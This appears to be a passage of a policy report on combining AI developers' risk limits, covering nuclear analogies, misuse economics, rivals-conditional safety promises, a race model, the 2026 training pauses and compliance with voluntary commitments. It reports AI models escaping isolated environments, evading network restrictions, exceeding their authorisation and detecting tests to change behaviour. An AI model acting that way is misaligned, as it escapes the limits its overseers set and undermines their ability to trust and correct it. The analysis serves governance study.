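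MIT's *The Future of Nuclear Power* (2003) shows how to derive a limit on each reactor's risk from an acceptable total number of accidents. The researchers considered a threefold growth in the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, which they expected to involve 40,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At a rate of 1 core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, that meant four accidents. They judged that the expected number should be one or less, because more would threaten public health and destroy confidence in nuclear power. A rate of 1 in 40,000 would have met this limit, but they recommended 1 in 100,000, which implies 0.4 accidents over the period. AI developers, by contrast, set their limits without first choosing an acceptable total.

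Even in the nuclear industry, decades of operation left the risk of core damage at a single reactor uncertain. By the end of 2002, American reactors had run for 2,679 reactor-years with one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. With so little data, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 106,000 reactor-years to about 1 in 480, so estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 both fit the record.

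Regulators have also disagreed about which unit the limit should apply to. The NRC changed its numerical objectives from risk per site to risk per plant because it didn't want to discourage sites with several reactors. As a result, no one had a regulatory reason to estimate the total risk of such a site. *On The Issue of Integrated Risk (2011)* reports that the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety held instead that the health objectives apply to the whole site and that the risks from all its reactors should be added together. The Seoul commitments resemble the per-plant approach, since their thresholds apply to one model or system at a time.

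Reactors at one site can fail together because of shared support systems, fires and floods that spread between units, common-cause failures and operator actions (Stutzke, 2014). An accident can also begin at one reactor and cascade to another. AI developers do not share a site, but information stolen from one company could help an attacker break into another.

The NRC has derived how a common cause affects the expected harm at a site with n reactors. If harm grows in proportion to the number of reactors damaged, the site's risk from such events is n times the risk of a single reactor, however closely their failures are linked. This is the same rule as for expected deaths, with the condition of proportional harm made explicit.

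Adding the risks together still leaves out how the failures are connected. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC's Susan Cooper said that "just adding" the risks of two reactors gave no new insights, and that her team wanted more from its whole-site study. The magazine also notes that two otherwise identical reactors may have mirror-image layouts with different weaknesses. Similarly, two AI developers that use the same published method may have applied it differently, so similar documents are poor evidence that their safeguards would fail together.

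### Attackers who can choose a model

Unlike reactor accidents, attackers can move to the least protected target. If several models are capable enough for an attack, a person who wants to misuse one will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. This is like Varian's weakest-link case, in which a city's safety depends on the lowest part of its wall.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, spread evenly over five models, and 10% succeed, for 100 successful attacks. Four developers then improve their safeguards until only 1% of attempts on their models succeed. If the criminals keep using the same models, successful attacks fall to 28. If half of those using the four safer models move to the fifth, the number is 64. If they all move, it returns to 100.

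The case in which half of the criminals move is probably more realistic than either extreme. Criminals may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may not be able to access it. In such intermediate cases, which economists call "weaker link" (*Weak Links, Good Shots*, 2007), poor protection at one point matters more than good protection elsewhere but doesn't determine the outcome by itself. To judge where a real danger falls between the extremes, an assessor would need evidence of how readily attackers switch models.

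The model with the weakest safeguards also has to be capable enough to help with an attack before it sets the level of protection against it. An old open-weight model with no working safeguards sets that level only for easier attacks, though a newer open-weight model may later do so for harder ones.

The risk from the least safe model can understate the total danger, because an attacker may try every model in turn. If each of five models has a 10% chance of giving dangerous help, and the chances are independent, an attacker who tries all five has a 41% chance of success. If the models share weaknesses, trying several would help the attacker less, because a request that fails on one would probably fail on the rest.

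When safety depends on the least careful developer, adding developers usually increases the risk. Varian shows that when costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join, because the group is more likely to include someone for whom protection is very expensive. A new developer with poor safeguards can therefore reduce the whole group's safety, and excellent safeguards at one developer don't make up for poor ones at another.

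### Defensive work that protects everyone

Some safety work protects people from every developer's models. If one company's model finds a flaw in widely used software and the software's maker fixes it, criminals can no longer exploit that flaw with any model. A second company that finds the same flaw adds no further protection. Because only the best effort counts, the assessor should subtract its benefit from the industry's total risk once, instead of crediting each developer that did similar work.

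The benefit of real defensive work often falls between the best shot and the sum. Five developers might find 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 software flaws. The public gets 100 repairs if the largest set contains all the others, and 300 if no two developers find the same flaw. An assessor who has only the five counts can't tell where in that range the benefit falls.

Other defensive work protects everyone only if every developer adopts it. A developer might publish an excellent filter for dangerous biology questions, but an attacker can avoid it by using a model that doesn't have it. Inventing the filter is a best-shot contribution, but how much it reduces misuse depends on the weakest link.

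Companies may leave this work to one another. In Varian's best-shot model, only the party that gains most relative to its costs contributes, and the rest benefit for free. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), with people who contributed in sequence. As theory predicted, free riding was lowest in weakest-link games and highest in best-shot games.

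The players bore the loss themselves, as in the climate experiments, so the findings don't imply that AI developers will protect the weakest link unprompted. The findings do suggest caution about general promises to support defensive research. An assessor should credit a developer for that research when the developer has done it or has firmly promised to.

### Dividing a total among developers

If accidents are independent, the simplest way to divide a limit is equally, so five developers with a joint limit of 1% a year would get about 0.2% each. But an equal chance of an accident doesn't mean equal harm. The NRC's staff met this problem with small modular reactors. One option was to split the existing core-damage goal among a plant's modules, but *On The Issue of Integrated Risk* points out that this ignored the smaller consequences of damage to a small core. Equal shares would likewise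 hold a start-up with few users to the same chance of failure as a company with hundreds of millions, even if the start-up's failure would do much less damage. Dividing a limit on expected harm would avoid this, if the harm could be estimated well enough.

Each developer's share of the work could also depend on its costs. When safety depends on total effort, Varian finds that the cheapest solution is for the party with the lowest costs to do all the work. This result assumes that each extra unit of effort costs the same. For AI developers, the first improvements are probably cheaper than later ones, so the cheapest division would spread the work but still give more of it to developers who can reduce risk at low cost. The others could pay them for the extra work. Without such payments, a developer would have a reason to exaggerate its costs.

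Whoever divides the total must also decide whether to give shares to models or to companies. If the limit is 0.2% per model, a company that runs five models with independent risks can use almost the entire 1% alone. Giving each company one share that covers everything it releases or uses internally prevents this. It also makes the company responsible for weaknesses its models have in common.

Dividing the total acceptable risk among developers works badly for misuse. Allowing each of five developers a fifth of the acceptable number of attacks has little effect if all the attackers use the same developer's model. In Varian's weakest-link case, the best outcome is equal effort from everyone, which in AI would mean the same minimum safeguards for every model capable of the attack. He also shows that a rule can support such a minimum by making a party that took too little care pay for the other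 party's losses when the system fails.

A fixed total risk becomes harder to share when another developer enters. Each developer's limit falls from about 0.20% to 0.17% with six equal shares, and to 0.10% with ten. The original developers would have to improve their safeguards because someone else chose to build a model. If they kept their old shares, none of the total would remain for the newcomer, and the cap would also protect established companies from competition.

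Reserving some of the total for later developers would reduce the problem. If the first five developers each accept 0.15%, the chance of at least one accident is about 0.75%, and a sixth can join on the same terms. A seventh would take the total just over 1%, and everyone would have to negotiate again.

If a newcomer accepts no limit, its risk must be subtracted from the total limit of 1% a year before the rest is divided among the five committed developers. If the newcomer's risk is 0.4% a year, each of the five must stay at about 0.12% instead of 0.2%. If its risk is 5%, no division can work, because the chance of an accident would be five times the limit even if the other five shut down completely.

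## Allowing for promises that depend on what rivals do

Dividing a total risk among developers works only if each stays within its share even when others exceed theirs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all linked their precautions to those of their rivals. An assessor who assumes these companies will keep their promises in full may therefore count protection that they can withdraw if a rival is careless.

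### How the three frameworks deal with rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most explicit rule. If another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

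These conditions would stop two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose both follow OpenAI's rule, and one lowers its safeguards to just above the other's. The other company can't respond by lowering its own, because it would have to stay more protective than its rival. But a third company with no safeguards would give both of them a reason to lower theirs. The main limit would then be the condition about overall risk, and each company judges for itself whether it meets that condition.

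OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its ordinary release decisions. Its internal Safety Advisory Group takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' safeguards, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to this decision, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. According to Fortune (2025), critics of the 2025 update focused on the more visible rule, under which OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

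The reasoning behind the rule is sound for some dangers. If criminals can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards, OpenAI's filters prevent few attacks, so removing them adds little harm. The reasoning does not apply to accidents, because a rival losing control of its model does not make OpenAI's model any safer to run without monitoring. Yet OpenAI's rule covers all its main categories of danger, including models that themselves improve AI.

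Google DeepMind states that its framework depends on others providing similar protection. If this refers to misuse, it is close to the weakest-link case. The statement doesn't specify what Google DeepMind will do if others provide less protection, so an assessor can't treat it as a promise to maintain its own protections or as a rule for relaxing them.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its planned rewrite by early December 2026, so its April 2025 rule still stands. Anthropic's version 3.4 also appears to be current. The assessor should check Google DeepMind's statement against the latest edition of its framework.

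### How small increases compound

Risk creep, in which every release passes but the total keeps rising, speeds up when the limit is a percentage of the existing risk. Suppose a company may release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, and the existing risk is an expected 100 deaths a year. The first release may add 10 deaths, bringing the total to 110, so the next may add 11. After eight releases, the total can reach 100 × 1.1⁸, or about 214, more than double the original risk.

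| Releases so far | Deaths the latest release may add | Total, if each may add 10% of the existing risk | Total, if each may add 10% of the original risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 110 | 110 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 146 | 140 |
| 8 | 19.5 | 214 | 180 |
| 12 | 28.5 | 314 | 220 |
| 16 | 41.8 | 459 | 260 |

The second column applies to the first rule. If five developers each released two models a year and used their full allowance, the total would reach 259 in a year. Measuring every release against the original 100 deaths removes the compounding, but the total still rises without end. Only a limit on the total stops the rise. If society accepted at most 120 deaths, the second release under the first rule would take the total to 121, so its developer would have to improve its safeguards.

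Real releases needn't each add 10% to the total risk, and a new model with better safeguards can lower the total if it replaces an older one. But OpenAI's condition that a change must not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk has the same weakness as the invented rule, because it doesn't limit the combined increase from several changes. What counts as a small increase also depends on how much risk the industry has already created.

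### From an emergency clause to industry-wide recommendations

Anthropic's policy had an exception based on rivals' actions from the start. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace how it grew in their assessment of version 3.0, published by GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case where a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI itself would help with the defence.

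The second version of the policy, from October 2024, made the exception much easier to invoke. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The rival no longer had to be malicious, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it said it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, although the policy opened with the promise to keep risks acceptable.

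Under the older policy, Anthropic began with strict standards for future models and could lower them if rivals did less. Under Version 3.0, of February 2026, it begins with more modest standards and raises them if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. The stricter standards are now recommendations to the whole industry. One is RAND SL4, a level of security that would protect a model's weights from theft by states. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped the pause commitment.

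It also dropped a promise about automated research. Under the older policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold but said that ruling it out was getting harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and moved the requirement for a strong argument into the industry recommendations.

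The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the rule to avoid applying it. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is changing a rule because it has learned its thresholds were badly designed or because it is about to reach them.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers it appropriate. This doesn't oblige it to pause.

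### What Anthropic promises about its competitors

The appendix on competitors in version 3.4 contains three commitments. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, a category that can also trigger outside review of Risk Reports.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay work as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
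| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall precautions, and delay work as needed |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying work |

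None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close behind, or when it can't tell how careful its rivals are. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell. Suppose four competitors all have good safeguards, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. It would have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time. In the other cases, the commitment to match them wouldn't apply, even though every company was being careful.

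Anthropic does set itself extra requirements when it cites rivals' risk to justify going ahead. If it finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in its Risk Report. It must also explain there how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits come from continuing, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report, but if the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it.

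These procedures make it harder for a company to quietly use a rival as an excuse, but they don't cap the risk. Anthropic defines a marginal argument as one that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", though the companies may be able to avoid those risks by acting together.

### Whether a careful company should pause alone

Anthropic's case for the new policy has three premises: total risk depends on what every developer does, less careful developers take the lead if a careful one pauses alone, and the world is safer with a careful developer at the front.

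One company's restraint can reduce risk even if its rivals don't follow, though it is widely accepted that the outcome also depends on other developers, and GovAI's assessment calls the collective action problem real. In the earlier example of five developers with a 1% yearly risk each, if one stops and the others carry on as before, the chance of at least one accident falls from 4.9% to 3.9%. Stopping may do much less to prevent misuse, because attackers can switch models. Rivals' behavior is therefore a better excuse for weak filters than for a company's weak monitoring of its own systems.

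Whether a company that pauses alone would lose its lead depends on how rivals respond. Anthropic says the situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Defenders of the change expect close rivals to use a pause to catch up. They also argue that a company can make a better case for a joint slowdown while it is ahead than after it has fallen behind.

The opposing view is that a pause would itself be a warning. GovAI researchers think it would have shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have led others to act. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway.

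A warning has to persuade people who don't already agree, and the evidence may be too weak for that. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either, and more powerful models are available by the time a long laboratory trial is finished. A company that paused on such evidence might look alarmist.

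The length of the pause matters as much as the evidence. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that the highest standard of protection for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, makes the same point in defending it. If the older policy had required that standard, Anthropic might have had to stop for years. A developer two months ahead could pause for six weeks and still be in front, but it could hardly stay in front through a two-year pause.

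Some evidence supports the claim that a careful leader makes the world safer. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later built similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic presents these as successes of its policy, though it can't show that its policy caused them.

Influence of this kind has to outweigh the risk from the careful company's own models. Suppose its one rival has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if the company stops. If the company continues, it has a 4% chance of causing one itself, but its example and research reduce the rival's chance to 8%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 11.7%, so the careful company has made things worse by continuing. To do better than stopping, it would have to reduce the rival's chance below 6.25%. If its presence also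 made the rival hurry, its example and research would have to do more to offset that.

Some critics add that a company is careful only if it acts carefully, so if it drops its precautions to keep pace with a careless rival, there may be little difference left between them. Anthropic can also lead other companies to lower their standards, since many modelled their frameworks on its own. Researchers at GovAI worry that others will cite Anthropic's new policy to justify weakening their own promises without copying its extra reporting.

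They still came to view the change more favourably, because they didn't think the alternatives were better. Anthropic could have paused when its policy required it and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception, which would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. The older policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause.

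However, Anthropic was late to be honest about the promise. The assessment faults it for letting people believe that the commitment was binding, and suggests that it could have promised more that didn't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. The assessment also argues that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since done so in essays published in September and November 2026.

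The debate therefore supports conditional promises in fewer situations than Anthropic's summary suggests. The argument for them is strongest when the pause would be long, the danger is misuse, and a rival's unprotected model is just as capable. It is weak for short delays and for accidents inside the company.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to study how competition affects precautions. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winning team's AI avoids disaster with probability equal to that team's s.

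A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e × s to it. But if it wins anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, its AI is more dangerous by x. The gain and the loss balance when

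s = μ / (n × e)

or at full safety, if this comes to more than 1. More teams and greater enmity both lower safety. Safety rises with μ, because teams that differ widely in skill gain less by cutting corners.

If every team knows every other team's skill, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead over the next team divided by e without falling behind. The average chance of disaster, with μ and e both set to 1, is as follows.

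| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's skill | 67% | 83% |

In the model, information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. This complicates conditional promises, which require developers to know how their rivals are doing. But the teams in the model learn only about skill. Information about safeguards could make the race safer if it reassured a developer that its rivals were taking precautions.

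The model supports Anthropic's promise to be more careful when it has a clear lead, since a leader can use its lead for safety and still win. It also shows a danger in claiming that the world needs a careful company in the lead. A company that thinks a rival's victory would be terrible has a high e, and will give up more safety to prevent it. If five companies each think they are the careful one, each has a reason to take less care. For five teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 with μ at 1 would reduce the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%.

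Real competition is more complicated. In the model, one team wins once and only its AI can cause harm, whereas real companies release AI systems repeatedly and several can cause harm in the same year. Customers may also pay for reliability, and one company's safety research can help the rest. The percentages illustrate how the incentives work and aren't forecasts for the AI industry.

### The pauses of 2026

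During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work without waiting for a rival to do the same.

| Company | What it stopped or withheld | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | An incident in July, and signs that Astra might have "Critical" cyber abilities | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training gained limited access to the internet | 11 days |
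| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | It dropped the October date |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next flagship model | Its own decision to require better safeguards first | At least six weeks |

In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the possible "Critical" abilities of its Astra model as a separate reason. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards, for models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra had reached the "Critical" level.

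OpenAI was also considering a joint pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating one with rival laboratories, though agreement might be difficult. Nine days later, a model in training got round OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company paused training on its own. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, and describes this as OpenAI's second pause in three months.

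OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a report that the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented both this decision and the pause in training as steps to meet the company's own safety standards.

Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and moved the start of training from November to January. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety and related teams, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress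 by January.

These cases show that a leading developer can slow down without waiting for its rivals to do so. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It did so even though its rules on rivals gave it a possible reason to relax its own standards.

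These pauses don't refute Anthropic's argument about long pauses. OpenAI's two halts lasted 25 days in total, and neither company stopped all its research. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop, because a company whose models escape their restrictions risks its customers, its reputation and its own systems. A harder test would be a model that worked well for its developer but endangered other people, and that needed safeguards that would take a year to build.

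Permanent safeguards can delay a developer more than a short pause. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power. If computing power were the only limit on speed and the monitoring applied to all training, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks. Over a year, OpenAI would lose nearly nine weeks of work, more than twice what it lost in its two halts. A developer that accepts such a delay regardless of what rivals do is showing restraint, just as one that pauses is.

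The cases also don't settle whether one company's pause encourages others to pause. Anthropic announced its delay two months after OpenAI resumed training, and within hours of the announcement OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards. People who see a pause as a useful warning would hope for this sequence, but it is weak evidence that one pause led to the other. Anthropic gave its own reasons for the delay, and both companies had been discussing a slower pace since September.

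### Measuring the conditionality gap

The conditionality gap is the difference between two calculations of the total risk. The first assumes that every developer keeps its stated standard whatever its rivals do. The second assumes that each developer relaxes its standard as far as its own rules allow, given how its rivals actually behave.

Suppose four developers each promise to keep their yearly chance of a serious accident at 0.2%, but may let it rise to 0.8% if a rival's chance is higher than that. A fifth developer has promised nothing and has a 1% chance. If the four keep to 0.2%, the chance of at least one accident is about 1.8%. If they all relax, it is about 4.1%. The conditionality gap is 2.3 percentage points, even though relaxing breaks no promise. If the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that all four will relax together, the expected gap is about half as large.

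The calculation needs an estimate of how far each developer could lower its protections. For OpenAI, the limit is the rival's level of protection, together with OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk. OpenAI must acknowledge any change it makes under its rule on rivals, so outsiders should at least learn when it has used the rule. Google DeepMind's statement gives no limit, so the assessor should report a range.

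Anthropic's change of policy moves risk within the aggregation gap, from the conditionality gap to the ambition gap. Under the older policy, an assessor would have counted the stricter future standards as promises, then added a conditionality gap for the chance that Anthropic would use its exception. Version 3.0 doesn't promise those standards, so their absence now counts toward the ambition gap. The total risk is the same as before, and only described more accurately, if Anthropic would have relaxed its standards anyway, but it is higher if Anthropic would have paused.

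The assessor should also keep the 2026 pauses separate from the promises. OpenAI's rule for halting development at the "Critical" level is already on the list of commitments. Anthropic's six-week delay lowers the estimated risk while it lasts, but Anthropic's policy doesn't commit the company to another delay.

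## Allowing for promises that are broken or cannot be checked

A developer that relaxes its safeguards as its own rules allow has kept its promise. Other developers may break their promises, or keep them in ways that outsiders can't check. So an assessor who has already corrected the total for conditional promises has to correct it again for both of these possibilities.

A promise counts as kept if there is evidence that the company did what it said, and as broken if there is evidence that it didn't. If no outsider can establish either, the promise is uncheckable. For example, anyone can check whether a company published a safety framework by the date it promised, but few outsiders can tell whether it protects its model weights against its own staff, because it has good reasons to keep the details secret.

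Some promises would be impossible to check even if companies kept nothing secret. Stelling and colleagues found that the vague wording of many frameworks makes it difficult to determine whether companies have kept their commitments. A company may also be unable to tell whether it has kept its own. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that recent models can detect testing and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this. A developer could therefore report its test results honestly and still be wrong about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

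### How much broken promises add to the total

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that five developers each promise to hold their chance of a serious accident to 0.2% a year, which together just meets a shared limit of 1%. If a developer breaks its promise, its chance rises to 5%. Each developer keeps its promise 70% of the time, so its average chance of an accident is

0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.64%

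If the developers act independently and their accidents are also independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − 0.0164)⁵, or about 7.9% a year. If they kept every promise, it would be 1%. The difference, about 6.9 percentage points, is the delivery gap.

| How often each developer keeps its promise | At least one accident in a year | Delivery gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
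| Always | 1.0% | 0 |
| 99% | 1.2% | 0.2 |
| 95% | 2.2% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 2.4 |
| 70% | 7.9% | 6.9 |
| 50% | 12.3% | 11.3 |

Stricter promises would barely help in this example. With promises kept 70% of the time, the total risk would still be 7.3% even if a kept promise cut a developer's risk to zero. To meet the 1% limit, developers would have to keep such promises about 96% of the time.

Developers may also break their promises at the same time, for instance when they all rush to release models. If all five always keep or break their promises in the same years, the average chance of an accident is 7.5%, close to the earlier figure. But the chance is 1% in years when they keep their promises and 22.6% in years when they break them, so an assessor who looked only at a year when they kept them would badly underestimate the danger.

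When some promises cannot be checked, the assessor should report the total risk as a range. Suppose the evidence shows that two of five developers kept their promises and one broke its promise, but there is no evidence about the last two. The chance of at least one accident is 5.8% if the last two both kept their promises and 14.6% if both broke them. Assuming that each had a 70% chance of keeping its promise gives 8.5%, but the assessor should still report the whole range because the 70% is a guess. Nobody has measured how often frontier developers keep their promises. The available evidence covers what companies disclose, whether they meet deadlines, and some known failures.

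### Whether companies kept their White House promises

The most detailed study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on the White House commitments of 2023. Fifteen of them signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. For the promise to protect model weights, for example, they asked whether a company worked with the weights in a secure environment, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations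 of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. No other company scored above 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

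| Type of promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir's score for protecting model weights, which is full marks in a table and zero in the text. Either way, this was the lowest-scoring promise, and at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

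Several of the promises that matter most for preventing severe harm have the least public evidence that companies kept them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming that covered every danger on the White House's list. By contrast, all 16 companies published what their models can do, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway.

The study also can't establish how much the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined two months later scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

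### Why a disclosure score can mislead

A score based on public documents can understate what a company does. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security could score zero for protecting its weights because it keeps the details private. The researchers could also have missed documents that companies had buried or removed from their websites. A zero therefore means that the researchers did not find adequate evidence to check the promise, not that the company broke it.

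The score can also overstate what a company does. Fourteen companies got full points for marking images and sound, but half of the 16 don't make models that produce either. Companies without such models could get four points for a promise that didn't apply to them. If one of them had 11 points out of 30, removing those four points from both numbers would leave it with 7 out of 26, lowering its score from 37% to 27%. All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to the same US government consortium, where they could share information, whether or not they had shared any.

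The researchers also gave full points for partial efforts, even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The 53% average can't replace the 70% in the invented example because it measures how many actions companies documented, not how likely a safeguard is to be in place when someone tries to misuse a model.

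Some companies judged themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta claimed that publishing material on its models' capabilities and limits fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws without stating that they covered its AI systems. Such disputes are hard to settle because the White House text doesn't specify what counts as enough evidence.

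Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did for each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. These reports would also help separate new actions from those a company would have taken anyway. The researchers praise a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside its actions, though they don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic kept its commitments.

### The Seoul deadline

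The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025 is among the easiest to check. The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, graded the 16 original signatories after the deadline. Six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The Midas Project (2025) gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic.

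The result depends on what counts as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from 2025, includes documents from ten of the original 16, among them Meta and xAI. But the Midas Project found that neither Meta nor xAI had fulfilled every part of the promise, and xAI's document was still a draft. METR listed IBM and Samsung among the companies without a published framework for severe risks, although IBM had summarised its existing rules for managing AI and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. A company could therefore publish a document and still be judged by outsiders not to have published the promised one.

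Some missing frameworks were only late. NVIDIA, whose signature became public three days before the deadline, wasn't on METR's list of companies with a framework, but it had published one by December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight signatories as having failed to honour the commitment because they still had no framework in November 2025.

Publishing a framework reduces risk only if the company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that it is often unclear whether companies do. By February 2026, outsiders had still done little to assess compliance, which Bengio and colleagues attribute partly to the newness of the frameworks, the scarcity of public information and the lack of standard audits. There is therefore much clearer evidence that companies have published frameworks than that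 they follow them.

### The 2026 company ratings

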